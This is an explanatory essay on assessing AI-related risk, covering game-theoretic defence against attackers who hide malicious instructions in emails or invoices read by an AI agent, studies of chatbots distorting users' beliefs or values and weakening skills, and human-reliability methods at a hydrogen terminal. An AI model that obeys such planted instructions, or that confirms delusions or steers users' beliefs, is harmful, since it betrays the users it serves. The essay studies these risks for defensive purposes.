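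Suppose a server is fully exposed on half of all days and fully secure on the other half, and an attacker who can tell the difference strikes on every exposed day and no others. Average threat and average vulnerability are both 0.5, so multiplying them gives a 0.25 chance of a successful attack on any day. The true chance is 0.5, because the attacker strikes only when the server is exposed.

The formula can also lead a company to protect the wrong things. For example, an AI agent might read customers' emails and suppliers' invoices, and an attacker might want to hide malicious instructions in one or the other. A successful attack through the emails would cost €10 million, and one through the invoices €6 million. Security staff can check all the emails, all the invoices, or a percentage of each, as long as the two percentages add up to 100%. A check always finds the instructions.

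Last year, 80% of attacks came through email. If staff check every email and no invoices, the formula gives an expected loss per attack of 0.2 × €6 million = €1.2 million, and any other division of their time gives a higher figure. But an attacker who learns that nobody reads the invoices will use them every time, which raises the expected loss to €6 million.

Game-theoretic models replace the fixed threat with a decision. The defender chooses first, the attacker observes the defences and picks the best target, and the analyst looks for the defence that leaves the attacker with the least attractive choice. If the staff check a share *a* of the emails and 1 − *a* of the invoices, an attack costs the company an average of 10(1 − *a*) million euros through the emails and 6*a* million through the invoices. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

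10(1 − a) = 6a, so a = 0.625

The staff should check 62.5% of the emails and 37.5% of the invoices, choosing messages at random so the attacker cannot predict which ones they will read. The expected loss is then €3.75 million whichever route the attacker takes. Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this kind of reasoning in 2007 to vary the times and places of its security checks.

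If attackers never adapt and 80% of them keep using the emails, the mixed plan would cost €3.75 million per attack, compared with €1.2 million for checking only emails. The mixed plan is better only if the chance that attackers adapt is above about 53%. The model also depends on the company knowing what the attacker wants. An attacker seeking publicity might prefer the emails even when the invoices would do more financial damage. These are real difficulties, but the company can at least debate them. If it relies on last year's 80% instead, it assumes without saying so that the attacker will ignore its defences.

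### When does delegation become a harm?

Even a model that predicts everyone's behaviour correctly can leave out part of what they stand to lose. In Hendrycks's equation, risk depends partly on people's exposure to a hazard, so the company that runs the hydrogen terminal could lower the calculated risk by forcing its neighbours to move away. The equation would not count the neighbours' loss of their homes or of any say in the matter.

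The MIT repository has a separate category for this kind of loss, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which Slattery and colleagues define as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or the systems making decisions that diminish human control. They add that people may end up feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled".

These outcomes need different evidence. A survey could show whether people feel disempowered, and a test could show whether their reasoning has weakened. Whether someone has lost the ability to shape their life is much harder to establish, because researchers would first have to know what that person wanted. One can also occur without the others. A person may feel powerless but still make good decisions, or feel in control while an AI system steers most of their decisions.

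The definition also starts with delegation, which isn't a harm in itself. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that delegating can save time and money. Under Bandura's definition of agency as intentionally influencing one's own circumstances, choosing to hand over a tedious decision is an exercise of agency. They warn in their longer description that individuals might come to rely on AI for choices ranging from meals to careers, and that organisations might follow their competitors and automate decisions in ways that are hard to understand or challenge.

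The repository's "loss of human agency" category overlaps with others. Over-reliance and false information have their own categories, but both can compromise autonomy, the latter because people who believe false information cannot make an informed choice. Counting only the entries under "loss of human agency" therefore underestimates how often the idea appears.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by a large international group of experts, classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, alongside effects on jobs. It focuses on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, and links heavy reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking and automation bias. This focus is narrower than the repository's definition and easier to test. Two of the assessment methods the report describes, field tests and impact assessments, could cover autonomy, but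 the report warns that there is little evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice.

### Does help from AI erode skill?

Researchers can measure loss of skill more directly than any other part of this harm. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues tried to map it across many jobs in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026). They gave an AI model descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database and asked for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent replaced or assisted the worker.

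Erosion of workers' capabilities accounted for 1,782 scenarios, or 21.3%. In 97% of these, the agent was assisting a worker. Most described people who stopped questioning or checking the agent's output, and the model rated the harm as "limited" in 79% of them. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that keeping a person involved can lead to a slow loss of skill that is easy to miss.

The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. La Malfa and colleagues caution that the figures describe their collection of scenarios and do not estimate how often anything happens at work. The 97% may also follow largely from the definitions. "Automation" meant that the agent replaced the worker completely, which leaves nobody on the task whose skills could fade. The researchers also described their own framework to the model, which lists over-reliance as a way for agents to cause harm.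 Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 of the scenarios at an average of 4.03 out of 5, but these ratings do not measure how often such events occur.

Evidence from colonoscopy is more direct. During the procedure, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one.

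*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some procedures without them. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5).

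Nobody randomly assigned the doctors or patients, so the season or a change in the kind of patients could explain some of the difference. If the fall in detection is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Suppose the AI raises detection by 4 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. If a hospital uses it for 60% of procedures, those procedures add 2.4 points to its average detection rate and the other 40% subtract 2.4 points, so the average doesn't change. A hospital that uses it for every procedure gains the full 4 points as long as the system keeps working.

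Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

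The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the third phase than in the first. Three of the experienced doctors found growths more often than before and three less often, which might be due to chance.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were using AI on some patients and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors go back to working alone, but their trial cannot rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

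Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of six doctors in Kraków in which those who had trained with an AI system later performed better than those who had trained without one. With only six doctors, though, one or two talented individuals could produce that result.

### Agency in chatbot conversations

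Some lost skills hardly matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They argue that a person loses power in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

A person might be deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI system could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. In the last case, they may not have lost any skill.

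Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI models to examine 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They mainly looked for the potential for such distortion, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations daily.

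"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of Claude conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

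These rates could be too low or too high. Many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it, so the signs of actual harm probably understate how common it is. But with such rare events, a few false alarms can inflate the rate. If the AI classifier wrongly labelled just 5 in 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the classifications were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which is a fairly loose standard for separating severe cases from moderate ones.

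They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential for distortion. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but higher when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would therefore miss the users who had not noticed anything wrong.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours that they believe support human agency and tested 25 AI models for them. They used one model to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each behaviour, and another to score the answers by deducting points from 10. For example, an answer lost seven points if the user had asked for help solving a problem and the AI gave away the solution.

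| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of money or convenience | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes a false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
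| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, though the changes between models are more informative. Newer models were much better at asking questions, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for its Claude 4 models. More capable AI therefore doesn't automatically support agency as the benchmark defines it.

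People disagree about that definition. When 468 people scored some of the same answers, they agreed only weakly with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the benchmark as a target to maximise, and acknowledge that each test covers a single message in English.

The two studies also treat delegation differently. Suppose a user has compared two job offers for weeks, asks an AI system to choose, and is happy with the result. The system would lose points on the benchmark for choosing. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, the user has lost nothing if the choice fits their values. Their definition of harm is better, but the benchmark is easier to apply because a tester can see whether an AI system made a decision, but usually not whether the decision suited the person.

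Neither study follows people over time. To find out whether an assistant weakens people's agency, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use one of two versions of it for six months. The volunteers would then make comparable decisions without help and say whether they still stood by their earlier ones.

### People who never chose the system

A chatbot user can at least stop using it, but someone whose benefit claim an AI system rejects, or who lives beside a hydrogen terminal, has no role in running the system and may not know it exists.

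Developers may give little thought to the people their agents could harm. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. The developers prioritized risks to an agent's performance, its adoption by users or the needs of clients over job losses and users' privacy. They were also reluctant to address problems they saw as outside their responsibilities. They all came from one company and had already worked on reducing risks, so the results may not apply elsewhere. But the pattern makes sense, because people harmed by a client's agent usually don't have the client's power to cancel the contract.

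The law gives some of these people a way to object. European data protection law generally bars companies and public bodies from using automation alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. Where the law allows it, people can often ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so a lender cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

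A right to object does little for people who cannot use it in time. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. The agency gave them ten days to answer its questions, which it sometimes sent to online accounts they no longer checked. A later review found that about 93% of the accusations the system made without human involvement were wrong.

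Counts of successful appeals, like counts of errors that staff report, can leave out most mistakes. Suppose an AI system rejects 10,000 benefit claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of those 1,000 people appeal and all of them win, the office will reverse 50 decisions. A manager might conclude that 99.5% of the rejections were correct, even though 950 people are still wrongly denied benefits.

Contesting a decision also differs from refusing to let the system make it, because someone who refuses doesn't have to prove that the system was wrong. But if the alternative to an AI decision in two days is a human decision in eight months, the choice is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Workers face a similar problem when responsibility for a decision is spread across several agents and managers. La Malfa and colleagues recommend that employers give workers channels to challenge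 an agent's decisions.

### The case for limiting discretion

A risk modeller could reply that every model simplifies. A human error probability helps an engineer decide whether the terminal needs a second shutdown valve. The engineer can make that decision without knowing the operators' purposes, and without denying that they have them.

This is a good defence when the missing detail would not change the decision. It fails in the case of the reviewer who relaxes, because leaving out the reviewer's response to an upgrade makes the upgrade seem to halve the risk when it may achieve nothing. It also fails when a company compares a design that lets people refuse with one that doesn't, because the model leaves out that difference.

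The modeller could add that people also use their agency maliciously or carelessly, as when they attack systems or watch videos when they should be watching the road. Researchers who study agency allow for this. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, arguing that an AI system should not empower such people. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that supporting a user's agency can cause serious harm if the user threatens computer networks or public health. An assessment that counted every restriction as a loss would wrongly include those that prevent serious harm, such as locking a weapons store.

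Limiting people's discretion can save lives. In 2004, hospitals across Michigan began asking intensive care doctors to follow a short list of steps, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin, whenever they inserted a tube into a large vein. Over about 18 months, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall, but few patients would want doctors to be free to skip these steps.

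The Michigan programme restricted doctors, but it also gave nurses a power over them that few nurses had held before. Except in emergencies, staff who saw a doctor skip a step were supposed to stop the procedure. An assessor who recorded only the doctors' lost discretion would miss what the nurses gained, and one who recorded only the infection rate would miss both changes.

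## Can one assessment include both error rates and agency?

An assessor of the Michigan programme could report the infection rate and note separately that nurses had gained the power to stop a procedure. Combining both in one calculation would be harder. Flehmig and colleagues attempt something similar for the hydrogen terminal.

The terminal's prediction model comes from *Towards Accident Prevention on Liquid Hydrogen* (2023), which applied random forests, a machine-learning method, to data from large spill tests. The predictions were accurate under different experimental conditions. But spill tests measure gas, so they provide no evidence about what operators will do with a prediction. Flehmig and colleagues want the risk calculation to include operators' responses as well.

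### One factor for the whole terminal

Their multiplier, socio-technical alignment (STA), goes in front of Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA = g(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

Here f is the likelihood of a scenario, c is its consequences, and g is an unspecified function. The total depends on the operators' attributes, on how clearly the system or its developers explain its task, workings and limits, and on the organisation's safety culture and training. A total below 1 lowers the risk.

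Flehmig and colleagues compare two designs. The naive design's only special safeguard is a voting mechanism, a common way to resolve disagreements between redundant signals. The safeguarded design adds a component that monitors the AI system and another that checks its input data. In an ordinary event tree, these additions reduce the number of releases the model misses, so the risk falls. But the operators' job becomes more complex, they may not understand the monitor, and the monitor, the model and the operator's own judgement may conflict. Flehmig and colleagues do not score either design, but they conclude that the additions could either reduce or increase the risk.

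These invented figures illustrate how safeguards could backfire. Suppose 10,000 dangerous releases occur in 10 million transfers. In the naive design, the model misses 1,000 of these releases, and operators follow 900 of those wrong predictions. Operators also ignore 5% of the correct warnings. The automatic shutdown fails 1% of the time.

| | Naive design | Safeguards, same response to warnings | Safeguards, worse response to warnings |
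|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model misses | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong predictions operators follow | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Correct warnings | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Warnings operators ignore | 450 (5%) | 475 (5%) | 1,425 (15%) |
| Flammable clouds | 13.5 | 9.25 | 18.75 |

The safeguards make the terminal safer only if operators ignore fewer than about 9.5% of the warnings. An analyst can work out this threshold from an ordinary event tree, without an alignment factor. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional equation can include such influences, but only as latent variables (hidden inside the probabilities), which analysts may neglect. The alignment factor is therefore useful as a reminder to ask how operators will respond.

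It works less well as a multiplier. Flehmig and colleagues say the multiplication sign "indicates interaction", but they do not explain how to multiply a set of scenarios by a number. If the factor applied to consequences, poor training would make the same gas cloud kill more people. If it applied to every likelihood, a badly aligned terminal would have more of every outcome, including successful transfers. The ranking of the scenarios would also stay the same, even though the problem in the example is the ignored warnings. If an analyst had already raised the share of ignored warnings to 15% because operators did not understand the monitor, applying the factor would count that problem twice.

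The result also depends on the choice of g. Suppose an analyst scores the technical part 0.6, the human part 0.8 and the organisational part 1.5. The average is 0.97, the product is 0.72 and the highest score is 1.5. Multiplying the naive design's 13.5 clouds by these values would give about 13, 10 and 20 clouds. Only the highest score is consistent with Flehmig and colleagues' statement that all three parts must be aligned for the total to fall below 1.

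The score can also lower the risk far more than it can raise it. A score of 0.01 would divide the risk by 100, but the worst possible score, 2, only doubles it. In the earlier SPAR-H calculation, a poor screen alone nearly tripled the operator's chance of error, from 0.25 to 0.72.

Flehmig and colleagues describe their case study as a demonstration rather than a formal validation. A validation might involve scoring 20 control rooms and checking whether the scores predict how operators respond to simulated releases.

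### Four analyses of the same terminal

An analyst could instead study the terminal in several ways and keep the results separate. Suppose the company is deciding whether to install the two safeguards. The next four paragraphs use invented findings to illustrate what each kind of analysis might add.

To estimate human error probability, the analyst asks how often operators fail to pause a transfer in time. In a simulator with the safeguards installed, operators ignore 5 of 100 correct warnings and follow 36 of 40 wrong predictions. These results match the middle column of the table, so the safeguards seem worthwhile. But with so few trials, the true share of ignored warnings could be between about 2% and 11%, and the safeguards stop helping at 9.5%.

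In STPA, the analyst asks how a pause could be late or missing. Operators have to phone the ship before they pause, because its crew must close a valve. The prediction covers 200 seconds. The call takes 90 and closing the valve takes 60, which leaves operators 50 seconds to decide. The manual also doesn't cover what to do when the monitor and the model give different results, so operators wait until the results match. The company could let operators close both valves from the control room and treat any difference between the results as a reason to pause.

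An analyst using FRAM asks how ordinary variations in the work could combine. After watching transfers for a month, the analyst learns that when a ship arrives early, the operator has to handle its paperwork and radio calls while also responding to the monitor's alerts. Operators silence the alerts so they can hear the radio, which makes them miss some real warnings. On nights when a ship arrives early, they ignore 25% of warnings.

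To assess work design, the analyst asks what kind of job the safeguards create. Operators used to decide when to compare the prediction with the gas detector readings, but now they spend much of the shift acknowledging alerts. They never find out whether a pause was necessary, and each pause counts against their shift's punctuality record. They propose giving the paperwork to someone else and reviewing every pause once a month.

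| Analysis | What it could reveal | Data it needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error probability | How often operators respond in time | Simulator tests, or records that count both failures and opportunities | Actions nobody listed and conditions the test left out |
| STPA | Why a pause might be late or missing, and who could change that | Procedures, control diagrams, response times, interviews | How often each scenario occurs |
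| FRAM | How ordinary events can combine into a dangerous night | Observation of real transfers on every shift | How likely the combination is, unless someone counts it |
| Work design | Why operators stop checking, and what they would change | Interviews, surveys, workload and staffing records | How often gas escapes, and whether a better job prevents harm |

The findings can change one another. Suppose 3 in 10 releases happen on nights when a ship arrives early. Operators then ignore 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11% of warnings overall, and the safeguarded design produces about 15 flammable clouds, compared with 13.5 for the naive design. The simulator had only one ship and no paperwork. The company would have installed safeguards that increased the risk if it had relied on the simulator's results alone. It could move the paperwork first and then test the safeguards again.

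Other findings should stay outside the calculation. If a new screen gave operators back some choice over how they worked but left the number of gas clouds unchanged, the operators would still have gained something. The company could report that gain beside the risk estimate, as it would report the cost of the screen, because converting it into a number of gas clouds would hide what had changed.

Operators can also make the estimate out of date by changing how they work. They might agree among themselves to pause whenever a ship arrives early, or to leave the monitor off. The assessment should therefore record the behaviour it assumes, so that someone can notice when the behaviour changes and repeat the calculation.

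### Linking the methods

Researchers have begun to feed the results of one method into another. *Systemic human factors analysis of hydrogen fuel supply in maritime operations* (2026) uses STPA to find unsafe human actions on hydrogen-powered ships, then links them to performance-shaping factors. It estimates probabilities with a Bayesian network and the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), in which experts rate the conditions for a task and a formula converts the ratings into a probability. Ahn (2022) had already proposed combining the two methods in *The hybrid method combined STPA and SLIM*, arguing that conventional task analysis would struggle to identify people's roles in future complex systems.

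This order makes sense because an analyst has to find an unsafe action before estimating how often it happens. The estimates may still be weak, because SLIM normally needs at least two tasks with known failure rates to calibrate its formula, and a new hydrogen terminal has none. Analysts would have to borrow the rates from another industry.

A FRAM model can also be used in a calculation. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) uses a language model to generate a FRAM model and converts it into a Bayesian network. The conversion can lose information because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, standard Bayesian networks cannot directly represent feedback loops. At the terminal, false alarms might lead operators to silence the monitor. The company might then make the alarms louder, which would give operators another reason to silence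 it. A network without loops would have to leave out at least one of these links.

The number of relationships also grows quickly as variables are added. Jackson and colleagues note that 5 variables form 10 pairs and 10 variables form 45, and that most current models of AI risk assume the variables are independent. Suppose an early ship, a hurried crew and unfinished paperwork each occur on 20% of nights. All three would occur together on 0.8% of nights if they were independent, but on 20% if an early ship always brought the other two.

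*The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) proposes a broader combination of methods. Fault trees and human reliability analysis would supply the expected performance of equipment and people, Leveson's STAMP would describe who controls what, and FRAM would show how variations spread. Slater expects the unified framework to predict how complex systems behave. This division of labour is reasonable, but he does not test it on a system.

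### Attaching the AI system to a barrier

Ringstad and colleagues, the safety specialists at Equinor, start with a company's existing safety barriers. A barrier can contain technical elements, such as a shutdown valve, and operational elements, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. They describe three ways an AI system can fit into this arrangement:

- It can be a technical element, for example if it stops the transfer by itself.
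- It can influence a technical element, for example by spotting that a gas detector is failing.
- It can influence an operational element, for example by helping an operator decide whether to pause.

In the second and third cases, Ringstad and colleagues treat the AI system as a performance-shaping factor. This is more precise than using one factor for the whole terminal, because the analyst has to specify which valve or task the AI system affects. The analyst can also see what evidence the company needs. If the AI system stops transfers itself, the company needs to know how often it fails. If it advises an operator, the company needs to test the operator with and without the advice.

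A single multiplier would still be misleading, because the same AI system can raise or lower the probability of error. Suppose operators who have only gas detectors miss 30% of releases. In the naive design, they ignore 5% of the 9,000 correct warnings and follow 90% of the 1,000 wrong predictions, so they miss 1,350 of 10,000 releases, or 13.5%. The AI system cuts their error probability by more than half on average, but triples it to 90% when the model is wrong.

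An analyst should therefore estimate the two cases separately. Ringstad and colleagues warn that a model can get worse as conditions depart from its training data, which usually contain many normal operations and few incidents. If the model came to miss 30% of releases instead of 10%, operators would miss 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 90% = 30.5%. The advantage over working without AI would disappear, even though the operators behaved as before.

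The framework also covers organisational problems, such as confusion over who is responsible for a task, loss of skill, and failure to set aside resources to maintain the model. But it represents operators mainly as people who perform tasks the company has defined. An operator who refuses a transfer for a reason nobody anticipated is harder to represent. Ringstad and colleagues see similarities between their approach and resilience engineering, which could help with this problem. They acknowledge that companies still need practical tools for applying the approach.

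### Measuring recovery

Paglioni and colleagues give operators a more positive role. They argue that making equipment more resilient often means adding components and connections, which can create new ways to fail. People can provide flexibility without that cost, and less stressful working conditions can make them more reliable as well. The paper then proposes a measure of how well a system recovers from a failure:

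ρ = (1 − q) × (1 − t_res / (t_mission − t_fail))

Here q is the reliability still missing after recovery, t_res is the time recovery takes, and t_mission − t_fail is the time left when the failure happened. A score of 1 means instant and complete recovery.

Suppose the prediction system fails four hours into a ten-hour transfer. One crew resumes after half an hour with a makeshift arrangement that is 90% reliable, and scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.5/6) = 0.825. A second crew takes three hours to restore the system fully and scores 1 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.5. A third crew decides that conditions are unsafe, abandons the transfer and scores 0, which Paglioni and colleagues call "perfectly non-resilient".

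With liquid hydrogen, a safety manager could want the reverse of that ranking. The formula treats lost time and lost reliability as interchangeable and counts a refusal as a failure to recover. Redefining the mission as keeping the gas below its flammability limit, instead of finishing the transfer, would solve part of the problem.

Paglioni and colleagues say that the formula needs validation and covers only what happens after a failure. It therefore leaves out an operator who prevents a failure by phoning the ship. The formula also has no term for the flexibility that Paglioni and colleagues value in people, so it does not distinguish an operator who improvises a solution from a computer that restarts itself.

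*Scissors Approach in Human and Equipment Reliability* (2025) also studies recovery, but uses an established method, CREAM, to assess the actions people take when something goes wrong during hydrogen refuelling, such as starting an emergency shutdown or finding a leak. A panel of five senior maritime professionals and three human reliability specialists judged that three of nine working conditions improved performance, one reduced it and five made no significant difference. The most common errors they identified were acting on the wrong object and failing to notice something.

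The study then combines the chance that a person fails with the chance that the equipment fails, using the same formula that IDHEAS uses to combine cognitive failure with running out of time. If an operator fails 5% of the time and the valve 1% of the time, the response fails 5.95% of the time. The study concludes that including equipment reliability reduces the probability of human failure, but the formula cannot support this, because adding a second possible failure never lowers the total. Better equipment may well help people respond, but showing this would require comparing how people perform with good and bad equipment.

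### Do different methods find the same problems?

In *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM*, Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to a published model of people who share a natural resource and depend on others to maintain the infrastructure for reaching it. A different researcher applied each method, and they compared results only after both had finished.

The two researchers reached similar conclusions about the main problems but noticed different details. The STPA analysis included users who leave because they can earn more elsewhere, while the FRAM analysis included political will, which could speed up a project or end it. Demmer and colleagues recommend using STPA first to prevent foreseeable hazards, then FRAM to study how people cope with what remains. This is sensible advice, but the main reason to use FRAM is to discover where people do the work differently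 from how it is described, and neither researcher could do that because both worked from a published description.

McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared four systems methods, STPA, FRAM, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL, on a hypothetical workplace. They scored each method against a benchmark analysis by counting hits and false alarms. STPA performed best overall, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was more skilled.

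In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) examined whether analysts using STPA, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and whether those results matched a standard. All three methods performed weakly to moderately, which is a reason for caution. STPA identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

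Experts also disagree when they investigate accidents. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts apply three methods for a total of 180 hours. Agreement was again weak to moderate, although it was higher with the method based on Leveson's STAMP.

Using several analysts may matter more than choosing the best method. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals who used Net-HARMS performed poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. If three analysts each found 40% of the risks independently, together they would find about 78% (1 − 0.6³). They would find fewer if they tended to miss the same risks, and someone would have to remove the false alarms from the longer combined list.

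The categories an assessment uses can affect its findings. *Evaluating the Safety of Port-to-Ship Liquefied Hydrogen Bunkering* (Waskito, 2026) assessed the refuelling, or bunkering, of ships with hydrogen by combining a fault tree with a Bayesian network. Using the judgements of five experts, it ranked human error as the most significant influence on failure. That category included problems with the interface between people and machines, which an STPA analyst might assign to the interface's designer.

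*Task Analysis and Human Error Identification* (Tamburini, Sgarbossa and colleagues, 2023) examines refuelling from one ship to another. In its detailed example, on radio messages between the crews, most human errors only delayed the work. The exception was a message sent too early, which could lead someone to open a valve before the crew had finished purging the pipes, so that water in them froze. The paper treats deterioration of the loading arm, which could cause a serious leak, as beyond human influence. A different analyst might have asked who inspects the arm and how much time they get.

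### Cost, access and comparable results

Slater recounts that full probabilistic assessments had become so expensive by the early 2000s that many analysts turned to simpler tools, such as tables that classify risks by likelihood and severity. A company that can't afford all four analyses could begin with the one most likely to change its decision. At the terminal, a few nights of observation might reveal the silenced alerts before anyone paid for a simulator.

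AI could reduce the effort the paperwork takes. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM analyses without human help, and found weaknesses in both models' work. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones could do. But if nobody has written down that operators silence the monitor, even an excellent model could not learn it from the terminal's documents.

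Real work can be hard to observe. The human reliability method that Tamburini and colleagues used normally involves site visits and interviews, but they relied on assumptions and expert judgement. Only two liquid-hydrogen refuelling facilities existed at the time, one in Australia and one in Japan, and both served the same ship. A company introducing a new AI system also has no existing use to observe. It could study a similar terminal for liquefied natural gas, run simulator trials, and then repeat the analysis after several months of operation.

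Analysts also need to speak to the people who do the work. The maritime professionals consulted for *Scissors Approach in Human and Equipment Reliability* held roles such as captain, chief engineer and chief officer. A night-shift operator may know more than they do about which alarms people silence, but also has more to lose by admitting that it happens. If operators expect managers to punish shortcuts, they will describe the procedure in the manual, and the analyst will mistake it for what they actually do.

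Someone from outside the terminal could conduct the interviews, and the company could promise not to use what it learns to discipline operators for ordinary shortcuts. Operators should help choose the questions and check the findings. If the company rejects their proposals, the assessment should include its reasons. Otherwise the company could claim that operators took part even if it ignored everything they suggested.

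Regulators, however, must compare one installation or technology with another. Depken (2024), in *Comparing the safety of bunkering LH2 and LNG*, chose quantitative risk analysis as the most objective way to compare hydrogen refuelling with natural gas refuelling. If one terminal submitted a FRAM diagram and another an error probability, a regulator could not tell which was safer. Jackson and colleagues warn that even numerical results are hard to compare when groups model the same scenario with different structures. Requiring a number from everyone would not be enough, since analysts' estimates for the same action sometimes differed by a factor of about 100 in the Norwegian simulator study.

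A regulator could standardise a test instead of the whole assessment. Every terminal might run the same 100 correct warnings and 40 wrong predictions with its own operators, on quiet and busy shifts, and report how many the operators handled safely. Companies might train their operators for the test, so the regulator would have to change the scenarios regularly. Each terminal could add its own analysis of what the test left out.

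The regulator could also ask who may refuse or stop a transfer, and what happened the last ten times somebody did. The answers would be harder to rank than test scores. A terminal with no refusals might be well run, or its operators might have learned that refusing gets them into trouble. The regulator would have to talk to the operators to find out.
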